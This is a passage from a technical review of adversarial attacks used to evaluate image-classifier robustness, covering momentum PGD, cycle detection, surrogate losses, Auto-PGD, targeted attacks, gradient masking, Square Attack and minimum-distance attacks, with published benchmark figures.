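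Gradient sizes vary a lot between steps, so dividing each gradient by its l-1 norm gives them all the same weight. The decay factor μ controls how long earlier gradients influence the update, and μ = 0 gives the basic iterative method. If a pixel's gradient keeps the same sign, its total builds up, and one gradient of the opposite sign may not reverse it. The contributions largely cancel out when the sign keeps changing.

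Momentum helped Dong and colleagues mainly with transfer attacks. They made adversarial examples on Inception v3 and tested them on the same network and on Inception v4:

| Attack | Success on Inception v3 (white-box) | Success on Inception v4 (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% |
| Basic iterative method | 100.0% | 22.8% |
| With momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% |

The white-box column cannot show any benefit from momentum, because the basic iterative method already fooled the undefended network every time. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) says that the basic iterative method, PGD and the momentum attack are unlikely to give very different results, and recommends adding attacks with a different strategy instead. However, Croce and Hein compared six fixed-step versions of PGD on robust models, and the version that most often gave the lowest accuracy used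 momentum with a step size of ε/4.

Their form of momentum takes 75% of the ordinary PGD step and adds 25% of the previous movement. In the one-dimensional example with step size 1, the first step still goes from 0 to 1. The second goes back by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 instead of 1, and lands on the adversarial example at 0.5. Dong and colleagues' version would still fail, since signed steps of size 1 from 0 can only reach −1, 0 and 1.

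### Stopping when the attack repeats itself

The endless loop in the example also happens on real models. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) uses this to save computation. With a fixed step size and no momentum, the next point depends only on the current one, so if PGD returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same points forever. The attack has already tested all of them, so more steps cannot change the result.

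After each step, their program computes a hash, a short code calculated from all the values of δ, and ends the run if the code matches one from an earlier step. Storing these codes takes much less memory than storing every change. The program also ends the run when it finds an adversarial example, a check they report is missing from the standard PGD code in three popular libraries.

Doldo and colleagues tested 12 robust models from RobustBench with up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4. They compared cycle detection with a version of PGD that already stopped on success, so the savings come from the images that survived. Accuracy under attack was the same with and without cycle detection for every model, but the savings varied widely:

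| Dataset | Reduction in the total number of steps |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, five models | 42% for one model, 90–92% for the others |
| CIFAR-100, four models | Under 2% for two models, about 96% for the others |
| CIFAR-10, three models | 46%, 95% and 96% |

Running time usually fell by a similar amount. On one model where PGD rarely repeated itself, hashing made the attack about 2% slower.

All the cycles they found lay on the boundary of the budget, and many had just two points. They suggest this may happen because the loss is highest outside the budget. Each step would then move the change out of bounds, and the projection would bring it back to the boundary, first on one side of the best allowed point and then on the other.

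A large maximum number of steps may add little. On all 12 models, the median successful attack took only two or three steps. On one CIFAR-10 model, the median run on a surviving image began to repeat within 33 steps, so the last 967 steps of a 1,000-step attack would have been wasted on at least half of those images. Cycle detection saves less when the maximum is lower. With 100 steps it saved 20–60% in several cases, and a ten-step validation attack would usually finish before any cycle appeared.

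A cycle shows that one run has failed, but not that the image is robust. In the one-dimensional example, cycle detection would stop PGD with step size 1 almost immediately, although an adversarial example exists at 0.5. Doldo and colleagues therefore tested a variant that restarts from a new random point whenever it detects a cycle, up to a total of 500 steps. On seven CIFAR models, the restarts lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points compared with stopping at the first cycle. On one CIFAR-10 model, they lowered accuracy by 0.27 points but took 14 times as many steps on the surviving images.

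They also compared this variant with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, which they ran from five starts with 100 steps each. The variant with random jumps gave lower accuracy on five of the seven models, by 0.6 points on one and by 7 to 12 points on the other four. Auto-PGD gave lower accuracy on the remaining two, by 0.2 and 1.0 points.

Croce and Hein, who developed Auto-PGD, had found the opposite. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of their six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 models. The average difference was small, with model accuracy at 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the strongest single fixed-step version. The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement. However, the 2025 comparison found a gap of more than ten points between two attacks that use the same loss and gradients. That gap could also come from an error in setting up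 one of the attacks, so the comparison is weak evidence for preferring a fixed step size.

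## Choosing the loss and the step-size rule

The versions of PGD described so far raise the cross-entropy loss, but an attacker wants a wrong label, and raising the loss doesn't always produce one. On some models, switching to a different loss function lowers accuracy under attack far more than adding steps or adjusting their size does.

### Why an attack needs a substitute loss

An attacker wants to maximise the 0-1 loss, which is 0 when the predicted label is right and 1 when it is wrong. A tiny change to the pixels almost never changes the label, so the gradient of this loss is zero at nearly every image and cannot guide the attack. Attacks therefore maximise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) lists eight surrogate losses, including four that came from automated searches.

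Three surrogates are especially common. Let $z_i$ be the logit for class $i$, $y$ the correct class, and $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ the probability the model gives to class $i$. Then

$$\mathrm{CE}=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j},$$

$$\text{margin loss}=\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y,$$

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

CE is cross-entropy. The margin loss is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. It is also called the CW loss, after a 2017 attack by Carlini and Wagner. Croce and Hein introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR) in 2020. It divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest logit, $z_{(1)}$, and the third highest, $z_{(3)}$, so it needs at least three classes. The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image.

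### What happens when the logits are large

Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the predictions nor any of these losses. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number also doesn't change the predictions, but it multiplies the margin loss by that number and changes cross-entropy in a more complicated way. DLR stays the same because the number cancels out.

This matters because computers store numbers with limited precision. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

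$$\nabla \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla z_i,$$

so each class's logit has a coefficient that depends on the probabilities. Take three classes with logits 5, 3 and 1, where the first class is correct. The table shows the coefficients in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic:

| Scale | Logits | Margin loss | DLR | CE coefficient, correct class | CE coefficients, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
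| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.13 | 0.12 and 0.016 |
| 20 | 100, 60, 20 | −40 | −0.5 | 0 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| 60 | 300, 180, 60 | −120 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

At 20 times the original scale, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1, and its coefficient becomes zero. The attack can still move because a signed step ignores the size of the gradient, but it only pushes the other logits up and no longer pushes the correct one down. At 60 times the scale, the other two probabilities are too small for the 32-bit format, so they round to zero. Every coefficient is then zero, and the attack stays where it started. The margin loss keeps coefficients of 1 and −1 at all three scales, although Croce and Hein warn that an extreme enough scale could in principle defeat it too.

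They found a real case of this in a CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. PGD with cross-entropy left its accuracy at 78.94% for all three step sizes they tried, because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack made the same loss much more effective. PGD with the margin loss and a step size of ε/4 brought accuracy down to 40.28% without any rescaling. With DLR, accuracy fell only to 51.99%, so a loss that ignores the scale of the logits is not always stronger.

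One way to catch such failures is to make the budget so large that any image is allowed. A working attack should then reduce accuracy to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in voting, ran this check on small ResNet-20 networks. A momentum attack using the cross-entropy loss still left one of them with 16% accuracy at a budget of 255/255.

### A higher loss without a wrong label

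Even when the arithmetic is accurate, raising cross-entropy may not lower the margin if there are more than two classes. Cross-entropy depends only on the correct class's probability, not on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The earlier one-dimensional example had only two classes, so raising cross-entropy always lowered the margin.

For ten classes, a loss below log 2, or about 0.69, means the correct class has more than half the probability, so the model must be right. A loss above log 10, or about 2.30, means the correct class has less than a tenth, so some other class must have more and the model is wrong. Between those values, the model could be right or wrong.

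Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example with two altered copies of one image, both within a budget of 8/255:

| | Probability of correct class | Highest other probability | Cross-entropy | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | Right |
| Second copy | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | Wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first copy, which doesn't fool the network. To see how often this happens, Liu and colleagues looked for images where PGD failed but another attack succeeded. On the three CIFAR-10 networks whose results they list, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 190 to 202 images where PGD failed. PGD's failed attempts had a cross-entropy about 0.1 higher, on average, than the successful Carlini–Wagner attempts. They put the overall rate at 1.5–3%, which is small but larger than the one-point difference between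 TRADES and plain adversarial training.

Attacks that use the margin loss can also miss adversarial examples. On another CIFAR-10 network, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 1.57% of images where PGD failed, but PGD succeeded on 1.84% where the Carlini–Wagner attack failed. Cross-entropy also has an advantage against classifiers that make random choices while running. Maximizing it keeps lowering the correct class's probability after the predicted label has changed, so the prediction is more likely to stay wrong when the random choices vary. In Croce and Hein's tests of such classifiers, cross-entropy gave lower accuracy than DLR in all nine cases.

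### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

Auto-PGD (APGD) works with any of these losses and leaves only the number of steps and restarts for the developer to choose. It begins with large steps that explore the allowed range and moves to smaller ones when progress slows:

1. The first step size is 2ε, enough to cross the whole range in one step.
2. Each move after the first uses the 75/25 momentum described in the previous section. The attack keeps a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
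3. At fixed decision points, the attack checks its progress. In a run of 100 steps these come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
4. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last decision point raised the loss. It also halves it if the step size did not change at the last decision point and the highest loss has not improved since then.
5. After halving, it returns to the point with the highest loss and continues from there.

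In the earlier one-dimensional example, PGD with step size 1 looped between 0 and 1 and missed the adversarial example at 0.5. If APGD starts from 0 without momentum, it jumps between the two edges until step 22, then halves its step size and returns to 0. It then repeats PGD's loop between 0 and 1 until step 41, halves the step size again, and reaches 0.5. With momentum, it moves from 0 to 1, then to −0.25, then to 0.375, and succeeds at this third step without halving its step size.

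The decision points depend on the planned length of the run, so the first ten steps of a 100-step attack differ from a ten-step attack. Croce and Hein found that the loss rose more slowly in longer runs but ended higher. A developer who needs a short validation attack should therefore plan a short run rather than cut off a long one.

Their comparison of APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD, mentioned earlier for cross-entropy, also covered the other two losses. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts, and the fixed step sizes were ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. The table shows average accuracy under attack:

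| Loss | Strongest single fixed-step version | APGD | Models where APGD beat all six fixed-step versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Changing the step-size rule lowered the average by one or two points, while switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses lowered it by four or five. APGD did worse mainly on models with misleading gradients, where steps of 2ε worked best because they made the search partly random. The margin loss and DLR were close on average, but on single models the margin loss was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better, so Croce and Hein chose DLR.

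Much of the difference in the averages comes from a few models on which cross-entropy failed almost completely. One had 85.58% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, cross-entropy was the stronger loss, reducing accuracy to 44.56%, compared with 46.03% for DLR.

The effect of the attack's loss varies enough between models to reverse a ranking. Croce and Hein tested a ResNet-50 and a smaller ResNet-32 that had been trained with a loss other than cross-entropy. Under APGD with cross-entropy, the ResNet-32 looked more robust, with 55.91% accuracy against 51.52% for the ResNet-50. Under APGD with DLR, it had 44.56% against 52.65%, and AutoAttack confirmed that it was less robust. A developer selecting with cross-entropy would have kept the less robust network, and running the attack for more steps would not have changed that.

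### Does the choice of loss matter on newer models?

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, ran PGD and APGD for 100 steps on 29 highly ranked RobustBench models. They also tested a loss of their own, the probability margin $\max_{i\neq y}p_i-p_y$. Averaging their results over the models for each dataset gives these accuracies:

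| Loss | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, APGD | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.5% | 70.4% | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| DLR | 68.6% | 68.5% | 56.3% | 56.1% |
| Margin | 68.6% | 68.4% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Probability margin | 68.3% | 68.2% | 54.3% | 54.2% |

Replacing PGD with APGD changed the results by at most 0.3 points, while replacing cross-entropy with the probability margin changed them by more than two. DLR did less well on ImageNet than its CIFAR-10 results suggest. With PGD, it was weaker than cross-entropy on 8 of the 11 ImageNet models, but its average was better, largely because of one model.

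The probability margin's gradient is a weighted sum of two gradients, one that lowers the correct class's probability and one that raises the leading wrong class's probability. Xie and colleagues argue that this lets several wrong classes influence the attack while still concentrating it on the most promising one. But the loss uses probabilities, so it would stall on the logits 300, 180 and 60, as cross-entropy does. The RobustBench models are a favourable test because cross-entropy, which shares this weakness, still worked fairly well on all of them.

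### Trying each wrong class in turn

The attacks above are untargeted, and the margin loss and DLR push towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. That class may be unreachable within the perturbation budget even when another wrong class is reachable.

Suppose a single input value can change by d, from −1 to 1, and that the two wrong classes, A and B, have logits that differ from the correct class's logit by

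$$A:\ -1+0.8d,\qquad B:\ -3-3.3d.$$

The model is wrong when either difference is positive. At d = 0, class A is closer to a positive difference, so the margin loss increases d. The attack ends at d = 1, where A's difference is still −0.2, and more steps do not help because the loss is already at its maximum on that side. DLR and cross-entropy also lead to d = 1. An attack targeting B decreases d instead and succeeds at d = −1, where B's difference is 0.3. Random restarts with the margin loss would also find B, but only from about a quarter of the starting points, and probably from a much smaller share in an image with thousands of pixel values.

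A targeted attack fixes one wrong class $t$ and maximises a loss such as $z_t-z_y$. MultiTargeted, the last attack in Gowal and colleagues' reporting protocol, repeats this for different wrong classes and counts the image as a failure if any run succeeds. Croce and Hein's version uses APGD with a targeted form of DLR:

$$\text{targeted DLR}=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac{1}{2}z_{(3)}-\tfrac{1}{2}z_{(4)}}.$$

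The loss has a new denominator because the original could make the loss constant, for example when the target is the class with the third-highest logit. The new denominator requires at least four classes. The attacks targeted the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on each unaltered image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leaves out 990 on ImageNet.

The targeted attack gave lower accuracy on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These are some of the results:

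| Model | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 54.04% | 53.10% | −0.94 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 46.03% | 44.28% | −1.75 |
| Rice and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 55.72% | 53.43% | −2.29 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 32.0% | 27.7% | −4.3 |
| Largest difference, CIFAR-10 | 48.41% | 35.93% | −12.48 |

Part of the targeted attack's gain may come from extra computation, since it took 900 steps per surviving image across nine targets, while the untargeted attack took 500 across five restarts. The extra steps cannot explain all of it, because the targeted attack was weaker on six of nine MNIST models.

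Again, the size of the correction depends on the model. Rice and colleagues' network led TRADES by 1.7 points under the untargeted attack but by only 0.3 under the targeted one. The budgets for these two tests were almost the same, 8/255 and 0.031. An untargeted selection attack may therefore be good enough to detect an eight-point decline during training but not to choose between two good training runs.

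### Stronger attacks at the cost of one run

Several recent attacks are designed to gain the benefit of many targets in a single run. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) makes the simplest change. Its variant A computes APGD's initial gradient with cross-entropy, then uses untargeted DLR for the main run. Variant A+ adds a few steps before the main run that push each image away from the class currently ranked tenth, and ends these steps once the tenth-ranked classes stabilize. Starting with DLR and continuing with cross-entropy worked worse than APGD with DLR alone.

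The table gives accuracy under attack at 8/255 for four WideResNet-28-10 networks, using 100 steps per run:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | DLR | Variant A | Variant A+ | Targeted DLR | Time, A+ | Time, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% | 275 s | 1,938 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 38.81% | 215 s | 1,241 s |
| SVHN | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% | 742 s | 4,965 s |
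| TinyImageNet | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% | 648 s | 3,294 s |

On these networks, A+ took between a fifth and a seventh of the targeted attack's time. Across all 12 models in the study, it lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 points more than untargeted DLR did, in about the same time. It came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack on every model except the SVHN one. The evidence is narrow because all 12 models were WideResNets or close relatives, and eight came from Wang and colleagues' work with generated images.

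Xie and colleagues built their probability margin into a two-stage attack. The first 25 of 100 steps use only one part of the loss, such as the correct class's probability, and the rest use the full loss. The step size starts at 2ε in each stage and falls smoothly towards zero. On all 29 models, accuracy under this attack was at most 0.37 points above accuracy under AutoAttack. In a timing test on one ImageNet model, the attack took 718 seconds, compared with 22,328 for AutoAttack. Dividing the 100 steps among five restarts weakened the attack by 0.2 to 0.5 points on all six models tested.

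SDM, the attack by Liu and colleagues, goes through several stages. It first lowers the correct class's probability, then pushes down the classes in second place, third place and so on, so that more probability goes to the leading wrong class. The following success rates are for two CIFAR-10 networks with the ResNet-34 design, where a higher figure means a stronger attack:

| Attack | Steps | Plain adversarial training | MART |
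|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 500 | 56.55% | 48.47% |
| APGD | 10 runs of 50 | 57.28% | 49.37% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 500 | 56.28% | 53.70% |
| SDM | 10 | 56.87% | 52.78% |
| SDM | 500 | 58.79% | 54.43% |

Ten steps of SDM did better than 500 steps of PGD on both networks, so it could be useful for validation. But Liu and colleagues chose the number and length of SDM's stages using these same networks, so the ten-step results may somewhat overstate its strength. On the MART network, the Carlini–Wagner attack closed most of the gap between PGD and SDM, which suggests that much of the gain comes from dropping cross-entropy rather than from the stages.

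Their compute comparison also puts APGD at a disadvantage. For totals of up to 100 steps, they divided APGD's steps among five restarts, so with ten steps in total each run had only two, far too few to reduce the step size from 2ε. SDM's average success rate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was 0.25 points lower than AutoAttack's, using 15–20% of the compute.

Guo and colleagues use several losses at once. Their attack keeps a small set of altered copies of each image and finds the highest value of each loss across the copies. It then changes the copies to raise the lowest of those values, using smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum so that it can compute gradients. The full version, with eight losses, beat attacks that used one loss at a time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They then analyzed which losses worked well together and built a version with only three, which also performed well.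 Every extra copy needs another forward and backward pass, so the developer has to weigh the gain against running a less compute-intensive attack for longer.

### Tuning the attack to the model

A developer can also search for the best settings automatically. Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023) did this in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* for an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools a model. For each of nine robust CIFAR-10 models, they tried 16 main combinations of loss, optimiser and step-size schedule, and tuned each combination's finer settings, such as the initial step size, on 100 images.

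All eight combinations with the margin loss (called the logit loss in the paper) were stronger attacks than all eight with cross-entropy. At a budget of 8/255, average accuracy was 64–68% with the margin loss and 83–96% with cross-entropy, compared with 64% under AutoAttack. The tuning samples were small enough that some scores fell well below AutoAttack's for the same model, so differences of a few points mean little. The gap between the losses is too large to be noise. It is also much larger than the two points Xie and colleagues found with PGD, so cross-entropy probably suits this particular attack badly.

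Tuning can also distort comparisons between checkpoints, because settings that work best on one checkpoint may work less well on the next, and the difference would look like a change in robustness. Repeating the search for every checkpoint would avoid this but would multiply the compute needed for validation. Switching from cross-entropy to a margin-based loss, by contrast, adds almost no compute per step.

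## Using black-box and minimum-distance attacks to expose misleading gradients

A better loss or step-size rule helps only if the gradient leads towards adversarial examples. In gradient masking, adversarial examples exist but the gradient does not lead towards them. A model with masked gradients can score well under PGD for any number of steps, so the developer also needs attacks that search in a different way.

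### Four ways a gradient can mislead

- A step in the model may have no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, which makes the gradient zero.
- The model may make random choices, such as dropping some neurons or resizing the image by a random amount. A gradient from one run can then be wrong for the next.
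- The outputs may saturate, as they did with very large logits in the previous section, leaving cross-entropy with no gradient. Very long chains of computation can also shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it explode.
- The loss surface may bend sharply near the image. The gradient is then correct at that point but says little about the loss a short distance away.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that the loss surface of an Inception v3 network trained on one-step attacks was curved. They used a one-step attack to make adversarial examples on several ImageNet networks, then tested every network on each set. The ordinary Inception v3 misclassified 69.6% of the examples made with its own gradient and at most 43.8% of those from other networks. The adversarially trained version misclassified 26.6% of its own examples, but 35–36% of those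 from each of the other four networks. Its gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, so the loss had not simply become flat.

Defences that mask gradients were once common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, all claimed to be white-box robust. Seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these seven completely and one partly, within the original threat models.

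They built their attacks around each defence. Where a step had no useful gradient, they ran the model normally but used a smooth approximation of that step in the backward pass. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random choices. The table shows some of the results at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255:

| Defence | Published accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
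|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Plain adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy. A developer who trusted the published 80% would therefore have added thermometer encoding to adversarial training and ended up with a less robust model. Athalye and colleagues suggest this happened because the network had trained on an attack that the encoding weakened, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

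### Square Attack

Designing an attack for each model takes time and skill. Square Attack, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, works on any image classifier that returns scores, because it uses random search instead of gradients. For an l-infinity budget, it works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, changing each colour in each stripe by either +ε or −ε at random.
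2. Pick a square at a random position. A fixed schedule sets its size.
3. For each colour, choose +ε or −ε at random and apply that change to the original pixel values throughout the square, clipping to the valid range.
4. Run the model on the new image. Keep the square if the margin has fallen, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the model gives a wrong label or the queries run out.

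The squares shrink over time, much as the step size does in Auto-PGD. With the settings that Croce and Hein used in 2020, the first squares on a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, are 29 pixels wide. The width falls to 20 pixels after 10 queries, to 10 after 200 and to 4 after 4,000. Almost every pixel value stays at an edge of its allowed range, so the attack always uses nearly the full budget.

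The square shape suits convolutional networks, which apply small square filters across the image. For a given number of changed pixels, a square fully covers the most filter positions. On an undefended ImageNet network with a budget of 0.05, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 401 queries on average when they changed scattered pixels independently, and 73 when they changed squares with one sign per colour. On another network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the opening stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images where the attack succeeded.

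Step 4 only compares two margins, so a zero or misleading gradient does not affect it. The next table compares Square Attack with PGD on three networks that mask gradients. Two of them use logit pairing and logit squeezing, defences that constrain the logits during training.

| Network and budget | PGD, one run | PGD, many runs | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained against l-infinity attacks, l-2 budget 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% (100 runs) | 2.4% |
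| MNIST, logit pairing, l-infinity budget 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% (10,000 runs) | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing, l-infinity budget 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% (100 runs) | 7.2% |

Many random starts can make up for bad gradients, but 10,000 runs per image take far too much computation for routine use. Masking can also weaken some black-box attacks, because they estimate the gradient from small differences in the scores. One of these, Bandits, left the logit-pairing network at 33.3%.

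Square Attack is a poor choice as the only attack on a network with useful gradients. On Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, it left accuracy at 61.37%, while Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss lowered it to 53.43%. Square Attack also needs more computation. If the attack fails on an image, its 5,000 queries take 5,000 forward passes, whereas 100 steps of PGD take about 200 forward and backward passes in total.

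### Transfer and decision-based attacks

A transfer attack takes only one query to the target per example, because the attacker searches for adversarial examples on a substitute model. Training a good substitute can require a lot of computation, but a developer often has suitable models from earlier runs. Transfer alone cast doubt on the published 80% accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training. Examples made on a standard adversarially trained network reduced the defense's accuracy to 67%, although they used no information about the encoding.

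Transfer attacks are usually weak, because an example tuned to one network may not fool another. A high score under transfer is therefore weak evidence of robustness. But if a model scores lower under transfer than under a white-box attack, that is strong evidence of gradient masking.

The Boundary Attack, a decision-based attack that Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts from an image that the model already gets wrong. It takes random steps along the boundary between right and wrong labels while moving towards the original image, and it rejects any step that restores the correct label. Progress is slow because each query reveals only whether the label is right. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that a good result can take up to hundreds of thousands of updates. At 100,000 queries per image, testing 1,000 images would take 100 million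 forward passes, 20 times as many as Square Attack with 5,000 queries per image.

Developers can normally read their own model's logits, so they have little reason to use an attack that relies only on predicted labels. The main exceptions are systems that return only labels and systems whose scores are misleading.

### Attacks that look for the smallest change

The Boundary Attack has no fixed budget. It tries to find the smallest change that alters the label, and several white-box attacks do the same. Let $r_i$ be the size of the smallest successful change found for image $i$, with $r_i=0$ if the model is already wrong and $r_i=\infty$ if the attack finds nothing. Then

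$$\text{accuracy under attack at budget }\epsilon=\text{share of images with } r_i>\epsilon.$$

Suppose a minimum-distance attack returns distances of 0, 3/255, 6/255, 9/255 and 14/255 for five images. Accuracy is then 60% at a budget of 4/255 and 40% at 8/255. One run gives the result for every budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each. These accuracies are upper bounds, because a smaller successful change may exist. The attack must also minimise the norm used in the threat model, because minimising the l-2 distance does not necessarily minimise the largest change to any pixel.

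DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the network as linear near the current image. For each wrong class $t$, let $w=\nabla z_t-\nabla z_y$. The linear approximation puts the boundary with that class at an l-2 distance of

$$\frac{|z_t-z_y|}{\lVert w\rVert_2}.$$

DeepFool moves to the nearest of these estimated boundaries, computes new gradients and repeats until the label changes. It needs no step size, because the margin and the slope determine how far to move. In the one-dimensional example where FGSM failed, the true boundary is at d ≈ 0.2764. DeepFool's first three steps reach 0.2, 0.267 and 0.276, just short of the boundary. If each step goes 5% further, the third step crosses it.

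DeepFool's weakness is that it stops at the first wrong label and never moves back towards the original image. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change.

The Carlini–Wagner attack makes the size of the change part of what it minimises. With $m$ for the margin, its l-2 version minimises

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+c\,\max\big(m(x+\delta),\,0\big).$$

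If $c$ is too small, the attack makes a tiny change that leaves the label correct. If $c$ is too large, the change produces a wrong label but is larger than necessary. The attacker therefore repeats the search with different values of $c$, which makes the attack slow.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, introduced FAB, an attack designed to find small adversarial changes more quickly. Like DeepFool, it estimates the nearest boundary with a linear approximation. It then finds the point on that boundary closest to the current image and the point closest to the original, and moves to a weighted average of the two, which keeps it near the original. Whenever the model misclassifies the image, FAB records the change if it is the smallest so far and moves 10% of the way back to the original before continuing. In three final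 steps, it searches the line between the best adversarial example and the original for a closer one.

Across 30 combinations of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and l-2 budgets, FAB with 10 restarts reduced average accuracy to 36.41%, compared with 45.09% for Carlini–Wagner and 56.10% for DeepFool. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB took 1,209 seconds, about a third of Carlini–Wagner's time. Its advantage over PGD is less consistent. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was the strongest attack in 13 of 15 cases under l-infinity budgets, though by only about one point on average.

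FAB resists some kinds of gradient masking because it uses only the direction of the logits' gradient, not its size. On a CIFAR-10 network with badly scaled logits, PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 90.2%, while FAB reduced it to 0.3%. But FAB still relies on gradients, and it is badly suited to randomized models because it returns images very close to the decision boundary, where a slight variation in the model can restore the correct label. On one such classifier, Croce and Hein measured 66.48% accuracy under FAB and 7.19% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

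### Why the attacks need to differ

In Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison, Square Attack and FAB gave opposite results on two CIFAR-10 defences, one by Xiao and colleagues and the other the second of two models by Wang and Zhang.

| | Xiao and colleagues | Wang and Zhang, second model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.28% | 92.82% |
| Published accuracy under attack | 52.4% | 66.9% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% | 69.62% |
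| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% | 29.73% |
| FAB | 79.28% | 29.10% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% | 66.77% |
| All four combined | 18.50% | 26.93% |

Xiao and colleagues' network keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which activations are kept, so the output jumps and a linear approximation is useless. FAB relies on such an approximation and found no adversarial examples. Square Attack does not, and a longer run of it with 10,000 queries and ten restarts reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images. Even the combined figure of 18.50% was therefore probably much too high.

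Random search was too weak against Wang and Zhang's model, but the logits still had useful gradients. Square Attack gave a robust accuracy of 66.77%, almost exactly the published 66.9%, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave a similar figure. A developer who ran only those two attacks could have taken their agreement as confirmation of the published result, although the true robust accuracy was at least 40 points lower.

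Combining attacks also helps when none of them fails badly, because they succeed on different images. On Wang and Zhang's model, the attacks together lowered accuracy 2.17 points further than the best single attack did. If a developer can run only one attack, the targeted DLR version of Auto-PGD looks safest in this comparison. It was at most 12 points behind the strongest attack on any model, while the largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

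### Checking for masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient attack is failing:

| Warning sign | Why it points to a failed attack |
|---|---|
| A black-box attack lowers accuracy more than a white-box one | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more, so the gradient must be missing or misleading |
| One step works better than many | An iterative attack can make the same move and then improve on it, so it is probably getting stuck |
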